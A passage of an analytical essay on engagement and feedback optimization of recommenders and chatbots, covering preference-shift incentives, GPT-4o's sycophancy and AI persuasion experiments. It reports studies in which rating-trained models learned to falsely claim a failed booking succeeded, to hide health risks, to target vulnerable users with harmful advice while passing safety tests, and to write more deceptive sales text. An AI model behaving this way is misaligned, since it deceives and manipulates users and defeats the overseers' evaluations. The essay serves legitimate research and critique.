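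The test could also have missed rare but serious harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025, including three who died. These cases were not limited to the few days when HH was available, and they do not show that ChatGPT caused the crises. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. By the usual sample-size rule, detecting a 10% rise in a rate that low would require about 2.3 million people in each arm. In early 2025, OpenAI was also not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

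Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, despite protests from users who found its successor cold. About 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day. Their ratings and return visits would look much the same whether they valued the model for good reasons or had grown used to constant approval.

OpenAI also lists what it considers when choosing rewards, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. Its examples don't include advertising results. Meta's account of AdLlama describes clicks as a reward for ad text only, and its account of CharacterFlywheel doesn't mention ad revenue as a reward. These accounts don't show what other companies do, or what the same companies do with newer models. Jiang and colleagues suggest extending their method to customer support agents, with rewards such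 as resolution rates and satisfaction scores.

### Modest gains from a strong starting point

Unlike AlphaZero, which started from scratch, these language models had already learned grammar, facts and a good deal about persuasion from enormous amounts of text. One showing of an ad with a 3% click-through rate provides at most about 0.2 bits of information, so learning to write from clicks alone would take an implausible number of showings. Live responses can much more easily shift a model towards some of the texts it can already write.

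This may be one reason why most of the gains were modest. In advertising, training on rewards added about 4% to 7% to the results of imitation, and Composer's quality improved by about 2% to 3%. Meta's chatbot had some lifts above 10%, but the product was new. The 28% rise in the acceptance rate of Tab's suggestions came mostly from leaving out bad ones. These results don't set a firm upper limit. AdLlama used a small model from 2023 and a single round of training on old data, so a stronger model that kept learning from responses to its own ads might do considerably better.

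People also had to step in whenever the reward went wrong. Meta's team found the problem with version 12 by comparing its high win rate with the live results. Cursor's engineers noticed that Composer was making far fewer edits. At OpenAI, testers sensed a problem before launch, but the company acted only after users complained.

Milder problems are easier to miss. When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to a March version called GG, which was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was also too sycophantic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that "the last couple of" updates had been. ChatGPT did not get a less flattering default model until GPT-5 was released in August.

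## Whether engagement optimization learns to change people

OpenAI's flattering update mostly won people's approval without changing them, but a system could also raise its reward by making people easier to please or to keep as users. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that feeds trained to maximize clicks do this by making users more predictable, so that it is easier to choose items they will click on. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the feed may push people towards extremes.

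A feed gains from users with concentrated tastes rather than from predictable users in general, since someone who ignores every post is perfectly predictable but never clicks. Suppose a moderate reader clicks on half of all left-wing posts and half of all right-wing posts, while a partisan clicks on 90% of one kind and 10% of the other. Their average interest in politics is the same, but a feed that accurately predicts their tastes can get a click 50% of the time from the moderate and 90% of the time from the partisan.

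Russell claims that engagement optimization creates an incentive to change people and that real feeds have learned to act on it. The incentive exists if a system can get more clicks by causing a preference shift, meaning a change in what a person wants or believes that is due to the system serving them. Once we assume how people respond, we can check this with simple arithmetic. It is much harder to establish whether deployed feeds have learned to act on the incentive.

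### A two-day example

Suppose a feed shows a person one item a day for two days. Ordinary news gets a click with probability 0.5 and leaves the person unchanged. Outrage gets a click with probability 0.4 on the first day, but seeing it makes the person like outrage more, so outrage on the second day gets a click with probability 0.8.

| Shown on both days | Chance of a click today | Chance tomorrow | Expected clicks |
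|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Outrage | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

A system that maximizes today's click chooses news, and tomorrow it chooses news again. A system that plans for both days chooses outrage, giving up 0.1 clicks today to gain 0.3 tomorrow. It doesn't have to be very patient. If a click tomorrow is worth γ times a click today, outrage is better whenever

0.4 + 0.8γ > 0.5 + 0.5γ

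which means whenever γ is above one third. The effect on the person does have to be large, though. If outrage tomorrow got a click with probability below 0.6, news would be better even with both days counting equally.

The planning system can learn to show outrage-provoking items just from records in which people who saw such items clicked more the next day, without any concept of outrage or its effect on people.

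X's published ranking formula doesn't count tomorrow's clicks. Pinterest's rewards include later actions, but only those in the same session. A feed that optimizes for immediate engagement can still strengthen a taste that it had no incentive to create. If someone who came to like outrage elsewhere has a 0.8 probability of clicking on it and a 0.5 probability of clicking on other posts, a system that maximizes today's clicks will also show them outrage.

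### How A/B tests could favour the same result

A company's A/B tests cover a longer period than its ranking formula does. Suppose that, by an accident of training, a new version of the short-sighted system shows outrage to 10% of people on the first day. On the second day, both versions show each person whatever that person is most likely to click on. The new version gets fewer clicks per person than the old one on the first day (0.49 versus 0.50), but more over the two days (1.02 versus 1.00).

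The new version would look worse in a one-day test but better in a two-day test. By the usual sample-size rule, about 20,000 people in each arm would be enough to detect the 2% gain. If the company launches the new version and engineers keep trying variations, versions that show even more outrage will win in the same way. No model has planned anything, and nobody at the company needs to know why these versions win.

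Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated a similar process in small simulations. They call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve performance, revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would pick up that behaviour, and hidden if it would not. In the two-day example, the incentive to show outrage is present in both systems but hidden in the one trained on today's click.

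In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a player repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect against its own previous choice. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. A learner trained only on its current reward should therefore defect, and ordinary learners did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating, although each still trained only on its current reward. Those that happened to cooperate scored better over time, so the procedure copied them.

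The researchers also simulated a news recommender, where showing people a topic increases their interest in it and people who dislike what they see use the service less. Selection among 20 recommenders made their click predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, since a recommender can improve its accuracy by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict. The simulation guaranteed some drift even without selection, and selection added to it only among recommenders that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly.

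A company that runs A/B tests selects much less aggressively than this. It compares versions that engineers designed, and most of its tests are too short to reward changes in people's tastes that take months to improve the metrics. Longer tests and retention metrics protect people from clickbait because they count the visitors who leave in disgust, but they also reward any lasting change in taste that keeps people coming back.

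Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that each learner's changes benefited a different learner. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. A company that moved users between versions this way would also lose the ability to measure long-run effects.

### Tampering with simulated readers

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) formally defines what Russell fears, under the name "user tampering". A feed can earn more clicks by choosing items that suit a person's interests, or by changing those interests so that later items do better. User tampering is learnable if the system can affect people's interests and would gain reward by doing so. The system exploits it if, in at least one situation, its policy differs from the one the same training would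 have produced if recommendations had no effect on interests.

In such a world, outrage in the two-day example would get 0.4 clicks each day, or 0.8 in total, so the planning system would choose news, which gets 1.0. In the original example it chooses outrage, so by this definition it exploits user tampering. The definition doesn't depend on what the system intends, but it is hard to apply outside a simulation because nobody can retrain a real feed on people whose interests never respond to it.

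Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea on a simulated recommender that offers a reader 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Simulated partisans become more partisan when they see articles from the other side. The researchers based this effect, in simplified form, on studies of social media. A strongly left-wing reader initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. No click probability can rise above 75%.

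The recommender trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action. For roughly the first quarter of the session, its choices helped identify which side the reader was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, which got few clicks but made the reader more partisan. For the remaining half, it showed articles from the reader's own side. It showed centrist articles to centrists, whose interests it could not usefully shift.

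A much simpler method earned similar rewards. It picked articles at random for the first third of the session, then always chose the source with the best record so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced tampering even though a mostly harmless policy did about as well. The result also suggests that a company might lose little by ruling tampering out. Neither conclusion applies directly to real feeds, since the researchers built the polarizing effect into their simulated readers. They acknowledge that the simulation reveals little about how tampering would appear in practice.

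### Predicting and penalizing preference shifts

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) propose a way to check a recommender before launch. They train a model on past recommendations and choices to infer what each person currently prefers, then use it to simulate how that person's choices and preferences would change with a new recommender. The model predicts a choice, adds it to the person's history, updates its estimate of their preferences, and repeats.

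The harder problem is to decide which shifts are unwanted, since people's tastes change anyway. Carroll and colleagues use two reference points. One is the set of preferences a person started with, and the other is the set they would have developed with random recommendations, which the researchers call natural shifts. They then train the recommender to maximize

engagement under current preferences + ν₁ × (engagement under starting preferences) + ν₂ × (engagement under natural preferences)

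The last two terms measure how much people would have valued the same items if the recommender had not changed their preferences. A feed that makes people enthusiastic about something they would otherwise have disliked scores badly on both. In tests on simulated users, all three terms had equal weight.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
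| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximizes immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, with the added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but the items people ended up choosing were worth nothing by their original standards. The added terms corrected this, with what Carroll and colleagues call a slight loss of engagement. Engagement was 30% lower than with the planning system, a drop few companies would consider slight, but only about 8% lower than with the short-sighted one.

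The researchers designed the simulation so that the recommender could do better by shifting users' preferences. Simulated users with particular tastes chose less randomly, which made them more valuable to the recommender. Carroll and colleagues note that real settings may not have this property.

They also trained recommenders on their learned model of users instead of on the simulated users themselves. The model estimated that the planner trained without the added terms would total 7.17 on the three measures, but the true total was 3.36. It still correctly ranked the version with the added terms far higher. A company could therefore use such a model to compare recommenders even if it could not trust the totals.

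The reference points would also discourage some good changes. Someone who comes to love chess through a well-chosen video has shifted away from both their starting preferences and the ones a random feed would have produced. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of caution, because their method flags every shift unless there is a specific reason to trust it.

### Language models that single out vulnerable users

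A language model can influence people by arguing, reassuring and lying, while a feed can only choose which items to show them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the reward. They started with a small Llama 3 model that already had safety training and used other language models to play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the ratings.

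Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool returned an error the user could not see. Users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users were wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.

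The smoking case is the closest to Russell's concern, because the model changed people's behavior and those changed people then gave it better ratings. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, but they argue that the results still matter because a small minority of real users may respond this way.

They tested that argument in a setting that resembled therapy. Some simulated users had background descriptions that implied they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and these users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The rest were independent and rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage such behaviour in them while treating the others properly. A company that checked a random sample of 100 conversations would find two with vulnerable users on average, and 13% of such samples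 would contain none.

The trained models often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language than they had before training. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores, which could give a company false confidence. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations helped somewhat more but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

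The experiment made vulnerable users easier to recognize than usual, because it put clues to their character in the text the model read. It also relied on the assumption that such users reward harmful replies. The GPT-4o episode, in which users' ratings helped produce flattery, makes that assumption more plausible but doesn't show how common such users are.

### More sales and more deception

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A model wrote two versions of each text, and a simulated audience of 20 characters, none of them especially vulnerable, voted for one. Training then made the model more likely to write texts like the winner. A second training method also taught the model to predict the audience's comments.

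On social media, training the Qwen model raised engagement by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. This means the trained model's posts beat the untrained model's in 57.5% of comparisons, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. With the same training, Llama's posts won 52.4% of comparisons, and the share containing disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Across both models, both training methods and five kinds of harmful content, the rate of harmful content rose in 18 of 20 cases.

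Training made the sales pitches more deceptive, but deception can't account for much of the gain in sales. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% increase raised the share of Llama's pitches that misrepresented the product by only 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41%. Qwen's pitches became 40–57% more likely to misrepresent the product, depending on the method, yet the share of comparisons they won rose by at most half a percentage point.

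El and Zou also tested one of the trained Llama models on real people. In 925 comparisons with the untrained model, people said they would be more likely to buy from the trained model's description 56.2% of the time, compared with 55.9% in the simulation. Training on simulated people can therefore improve results with real people, at least when the text is short and the outcome is a stated preference.

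The audience judged only the messages, so a false claim had no later consequences. A real customer can return a product that doesn't match its description and avoid the seller afterwards. A seller that trained its model on returns and repeat purchases would probably see less of this deception, except in claims that customers can't easily check.

### When a recommender learns from a campaign

Outside simulations, it is hard to tell whether a person has changed or the recommender has become better at predicting their preferences. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which this distinction matters. In spring 2022, a large Chinese short-video app ran a campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the app ranked these clips higher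 between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed.

The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the campaign group received a clip, compared with 2% of the control group. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the campaign group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. The difference in total use fell to about 1% and disappeared after the sixth week.

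Luo and colleagues think that the app had been showing some people less celebrity content than they wanted, and that the campaign acted as forced exploration, which let the recommender correct the mistake. In the eight weeks afterwards, games took up a 3.9% larger share of the campaign group's recommendations than of the control group's, and anime a 2.5% larger share, while the share of videos about books fell by 2.4%. Subjects that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign tended to gain the most. The campaign did not change how live streams were ranked, and people watched them as much as before, so they had probably not just grown fonder of the app.

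On this account, the recommender discovered tastes that people already had. The evidence fits but leaves room for doubt:

- Celebrity content itself gained only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than games.
- People became more likely to watch what the app recommended in almost every category, which could reflect better recommendations or a greater appetite for videos.
- The feeds of people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content appeared to change most, as the theory predicts, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.
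- If the clips alone caused the effect, receiving one raised late-night use by 93%, which is a lot for a video of under 30 seconds.

The app's developers could have separated the two explanations by giving half of the campaign group a recommender that had not been trained on data from the campaign week. If these people had kept staying up later, the developers would have known that the campaign had changed them, whereas a return to normal use would have meant that the lasting effect came from the updated feed.

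Either way, clips meant to discourage late-night viewing led to more of it because the feed was trained on engagement. Nobody at the app had to intend this. The recommender learned from what people watched, and its data didn't include the purpose of the clips.

### What weeks without an effect can exclude

Experiments on political attitudes have often found little effect. Researchers who tested chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram for three months around the 2020 US election detected no significant change in polarization. Participants in the workshop on ranking signals also reported very small effects. The hostility that Milli and colleagues measured right after people read Twitter's ranked tweets may fade within hours.

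These results make it unlikely that ranking has a large, quick effect on the average user, but they are much less informative about slow effects. Suppose a feed moves people's attitudes by 0.01 standard deviations a month. After three months the effect is 0.03, and detecting it takes about 18,000 completed surveys in each arm. If the effect kept growing at the same rate, it would reach 1.2 standard deviations after ten years, a very large change. Most such effects probably level off long before that, as people's responses to Google's ads did, but a three-month experiment can't show at what level.

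These experiments could also miss a strong effect on a few people. If 2% of users moved by half a standard deviation and nobody else moved, the average would change by only 0.01 standard deviations. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, training on feedback concentrated the harm on such a minority, which is a reason to look for this pattern.

People in the 2020 experiments had generally used ranked feeds for years, so the experiments tested whether three months without ranking would undo any influence it had already had, which is different from testing the effect of introducing it. Someone who had come to follow partisan accounts through a ranked feed would still see them in a chronological one. Politicians and journalists also write with ranking in mind, and people with and without ranked feeds both read what they write, so comparing the two groups misses that effect.

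Attitude surveys can't show whether a system has learned to change people, either. A feed might polarize its users as a by-product, without gaining clicks from it. Or it might have learned to turn casual viewers into devoted fans of video games, which a survey about politics wouldn't detect. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

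A company could measure some of this with the method Google used to study ads. It would randomly assign users to a recommender trained on immediate responses or one trained on engagement over several months, then give both groups the same feed and see whether their choices still differed. The company could also check whether the long-run recommender had given up early clicks to show people the items that changed them, as the planning system does in the two-day example.

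## How far outcome feedback could improve AI persuasion

Political campaigns deliberately try to change people's minds, unlike feeds, which may change what people want as a side effect. American campaigns have tested ads on voters for years, and the results give some idea of how much measuring responses can improve persuasion. In more recent experiments, chatbots shifted opinions much more than ads usually do, although most of the effect faded within months.

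### What campaigns gain from testing ads

The company Swayable tests ads for political campaigns. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed all of its experiments on candidate ads from the 2018 and 2020 US elections. Because the archive was complete, campaigns could not leave out ads that had failed. The 146 experiments covered 617 video ads, all for Democrats or against Republicans, and more than 500,000 people. Each person watched a campaign ad or an unrelated public service announcement, then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate.

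| Races | Average effect of an ad (points) | Standard deviation between ads | Best of five ads, with perfect tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below president | 2.3 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 2020, below president | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 2020, president | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes the ads' true effects follow a bell curve and the campaign can tell which of its five ads is best. Under those assumptions, picking the best ad would make the advertising about 45% to 75% more effective than picking one at random.

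Real tests are less reliable. Those for the presidential race typically showed each ad to around 700 people. If chance moves each result by about one point, the top-scoring ad of five in the presidential race would on average be only 0.1 points better than one picked at random, compared with 0.35 points if the tests were perfect. In the 2018 races, where the ads differed more, equally noisy tests would still achieve more than 80% of the gain from perfect tests.

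Campaigns have few good alternatives to testing. Hewitt and colleagues found that an ad's tone, speaker, emotional appeal and many other features explained very little of its effect, and features associated with stronger ads in 2018 did not predict stronger ads in similar races in 2020. Based on simulations, they suggest that a campaign may do best to spend more than 10% of its media budget on experiments. The benefit goes mainly to rich campaigns, because a better ad is worth most to those who can show it to millions of people.

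### Matching ads to people

Feedback can also show which ad suits which person. In 2022 Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested ads on more than 23,000 people and trained a model on the results to match ads to viewers. They then compared several strategies on more than 5,000 new people. Matching on a single attribute, such as party, could be 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the best ad, according to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. Adding more attributes, up to four, gave no further gain. The advantage of matching varied a lot between the two policies in the study and was smaller in a second experiment.

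The model may have had too little data. Four yes-or-no attributes divide people into 16 groups, so each group's estimate would rest on about a sixteenth of the responses. A language model can tailor messages without such data, but this has not clearly helped either. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, messages that GPT-4 wrote for people's actual political and demographic attributes were no more persuasive than its best message for everyone. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* also reports no clear advantage for customized messages over a generic one.

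### Why votes give poor feedback

All these tests relied on survey answers that people gave within minutes. A campaign wants votes, which may come months later, and it can't find out how any one person voted because ballots are secret. Researchers have to use what people report afterwards, official records of who turned out, or vote totals for whole areas.

Votes would be noisy feedback even if campaigns could see them. When support is near 50%, detecting a change of one percentage point takes 40,000 people in each arm by the usual sample-size rule, and detecting a tenth of a point takes 4 million. In a state with five million voters, a tenth of a point is 5,000 people, which can decide a very close race, so a campaign could win because of an improvement it could not detect.

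Large trials of online ads have mostly found effects too small to measure well. In *Does digital advertising affect vote choice?*, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomly assigned Florida ZIP codes to receive Facebook and Instagram ads in 2018. People saw the ads more than 1.1 million times, but the estimated effects on the Democratic vote share were very small.

A much bigger trial in 2020 involved two million persuadable voters in five battleground states. Over eight months, an $8.9 million programme showed people in the treatment group an average of 754 ads designed to turn them against Donald Trump and towards Joe Biden. The ads had no detectable effect on overall turnout. Turnout seemed to rise by 0.4 percentage points among Biden leaners and fall by 0.3 points among Trump leaners, but the first estimate was only twice its standard error and the second was no larger than its standard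 error.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, took ads away instead of adding them. For the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, they removed political ads from the feeds of random subsets of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political ads a week. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization, turnout or opinions of the candidates. The experiment could have missed a change in turnout of up to about 0.7 percentage points. (The paper prints this limit as 0.0069 percentage points, but a sample of this size can't be that precise, so the figure is presumably a proportion.)

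An ad's effect can be too small for an experiment to detect and still be worth paying for. A Cato Institute brief on the experiment estimates that $1,000 of these Facebook and Instagram ads gained at most 30 net votes. The true number could be zero, but it could also be higher than the 6 or so votes that earlier research estimated for television.

Campaigns get quick and reliable feedback on donations. Of the presidential ads that Facebook users in the control group saw, 46% asked for money and 26% aimed to persuade. Campaigns always need money, but they may also run more fundraising ads because donations are easy to measure. David Rand, one of the researchers behind the targeting study, told MIT News that a company selling widgets can see who bought one and keep improving its targeting, but reliable information about voters' attitudes and decisions is much harder to get.

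### A reward model for changing minds

Survey answers are a poor substitute for votes, but they are available soon enough to use for improving a chatbot. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to a language model. In the treatment groups, the model argued for a particular position in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average.

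The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a person's opinion would change, given the conversation so far. At every turn, the chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. They did not use the reward model to retrain the chatbot, so this method could only select among replies the chatbot could already produce. Drafting more replies brings diminishing returns. If the replies' scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 is about 1.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of 20 is about 1.9.

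This method made two open Llama models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive on average. The smaller one's effect on opinions rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. The commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, and nothing in one of the two experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that these models' drafts were so similar that using the reward model to choose among them made little difference.

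Two other uses of data helped less. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect on persuasion. Giving models information about the participant added 0.4 points on average, and no method of personalization added more than one point.

The reward model also reduced the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Other ways of increasing persuasion reduced accuracy more. The best of eight prompts, which told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, was 27% more persuasive than one that just told it to be as persuasive as possible. But with the facts prompt, 62% of claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points. With those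 combinations, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

False claims seem to have been a by-product of making many claims quickly. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to invent facts, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. A reward that penalized falsehoods might therefore reduce persuasion only slightly, although none of the training methods in the study included such a penalty.

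### Chatbots against expert persuaders

A language model can be a strong persuader without training on outcome feedback. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared current models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations. The researchers gave the models a prompt that had done well in earlier experiments, but did not train them on the results of conversations.

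The human experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points relative to a conversation unrelated to politics. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders.

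For a second study, 43 of the debaters came back and received outcome feedback of their own. A tool showed them how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and what an AI would have written in their place. After eight hours with it they did 1.0 point better, which could easily be chance. Each debater had only about 18 past conversations to learn from. If individual results had a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over 18 of them would have a standard error of almost five points, so any difference a debater saw between two styles of argument would mostly have been due to chance.

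The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion very well across groups of humans and AI systems, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

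This makes further large gains look difficult. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points for each doubling. If that relationship continued, another doubling would add about 2.6 points, but people would have to read about 74 claims in 15 minutes. The comparison doesn't rule out gains from better arguments, since all the AI systems in it used much the same strategy.

All of this took place in writing between strangers. Experienced negotiators, or friends the person already trusts, might do better than debaters.

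### From opinions to actions

Agreeing with a policy takes no effort, so researchers have also measured what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), participants talked to an AI about one of eight real petitions. To sign, they had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. In the expert study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser. The canvassers came from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

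| Outcome | Persuader | Effect at once, compared with a control group | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a policy (0–100) | AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points, mostly after about 10 months |
| Agreement with a policy (0–100) | Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, not significant |
| Share of the £1 bonus donated | AI | 21.3 points | Not detectable after 4.5 months |
| Share of the £1 bonus donated | Canvasser | 6.6 points | Not detectable after 4.5 months |
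| Signing a petition | AI | 12.8 and 19.7 points in two experiments | Not reported |

The AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising donations on the day. Months later, participants received a new £1 bonus and decided again how much to give. By then, neither the AI's group nor the canvassers' group gave detectably more than people who had never talked about the charity.

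Changes in opinion lasted a little better. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the later study, about 14% of the AI's effect remained when 2,782 people answered the same questions again in September 2026. The studies used different models and participants, but together they suggest that most of the fading happens early and that a small part of the effect may persist for a long time.

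Slow outcomes would make training much harder. The AI's lead over human persuaders fell from 5.6 points to 1.5. With the same noise, detecting the smaller lead would take about 14 times as many people, and developers would have to wait most of a year for the result.

A regular chatbot user could have many such conversations. If each monthly conversation added 10 points and 40% of the accumulated effect remained by the next month, the total would level off at about 17 points. No one knows whether later conversations would add as much as the first, or whether people would tire of the subject.

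### Little information from each conversation

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), gives a reason to expect slow progress. A language model can learn something from every word when it is trained to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it may write a very long answer and be trained only on whether that answer was right, so it learns far less from the same amount of computing.

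Persuasion fits this description. The AI systems in the expert study wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, and a yes-or-no answer at the end would provide at most one bit of information about all those words. A rating from 0 to 100 can provide more, but much of it reflects the person's mood, their earlier opinions or how carefully they read. An AI solving mathematics problems can at least make millions of attempts without developers paying people to read them.

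The usual reply is that pretraining has already supplied most of the skill, so feedback only has to select from it, as clicks did for Meta's ad-writing model AdLlama. Collecting that feedback can be cheap. At the £12 an hour that participants in the expert study earned, 56,283 nine-minute conversations would cost about £100,000, and that many were enough to make a small model 50% more persuasive.

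If pretraining supplies most of a model's persuasive skill, outcome feedback may have little left to add. The gain of 0.6 points for commercial models is consistent with that, but it's a weak test of how much feedback could add, because choosing the best of 20 drafts is a mild form of optimization. A company that trained a leading model over many rounds of new conversations could get much more out of the same kind of data.

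Large companies have far more data than researchers do. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, so finding 40,000 people for each arm of a test would be easy. But a chatbot company does not normally know what its users think about a policy before and after a conversation. It would have to ask them or guess from what they write.

### Experts' judgment and measured outcomes

Results from the eight prompts in the 2025 experiments support Silver and Sutton's case for learning from consequences instead of expert opinion. Several of the prompts came from respected theories of persuasion, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. In these experiments, both methods changed opinions less than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. A developer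 who had trained a chatbot on experts' ratings, rather than on measured changes in opinion, might have taught it these methods.

Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that actions in the world and their consequences take time, which may naturally limit how fast AI systems improve. This limit applies strongly to persuasion. A chatbot that learned from survey answers could complete a round of training in days, while one that learned from opinions measured ten months later could complete about one round a year. Learning from national election results would take even longer per round.

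A developer in a hurry would therefore use a fast proxy, but the petition experiments show that such a proxy can be misleading. Across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, effects on support for a petition had almost no correlation with effects on signing it (0.05). Across eight strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18. Providing information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others.

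With so few conditions, these correlations are very uncertain. The first is compatible with values from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate link could still exist. A weak link is plausible, however, because convincing an opponent is a different task from getting a supporter to act. Changes of opinion were concentrated among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had.

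Even if a poor proxy led a campaign to choose the worst of the eight strategies, the campaign would still get about two-thirds of the best strategy's effect on signatures. All eight were much better than no conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle may be getting people to take part rather than finding the right technique.

That obstacle is serious. If one voter in a hundred agreed to a 14-minute chatbot conversation that moved their opinion on a policy by 12.9 points, the average shift across all voters would be 0.13 points. That is much less than the 0.8 points by which the average presidential ad moved survey participants who watched it. If anything, this comparison favors the chatbot, since opinions on a policy are probably easier to change than a choice between presidential candidates.

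### When audiences and rivals respond

Lessons about persuasion can also go out of date because people react to them, as with the 2018 ad features that stopped working by 2020. Voters see each message alongside many others, and an opponent can change its own message in reply. Chess players adapt too, but AlphaZero could practise against an improving copy of itself, while a campaign has to wait for real political contests to face new opponents.

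Audiences might become wary of chatbots that argue with them, though evidence for this is weak so far. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect. But people have had only a few years to get used to such messages, and may become more suspicious after a bad experience.

Fast-changing preferences make old data useless, but they can make live feedback more valuable, so change does not always favour the audience. If an argument stays persuasive for only a month, an organization that can test new ones every day has an advantage over a rival that runs one survey a season. Meta needed recent conversations to keep its character chatbot engaging, and it had a constant supply of them.

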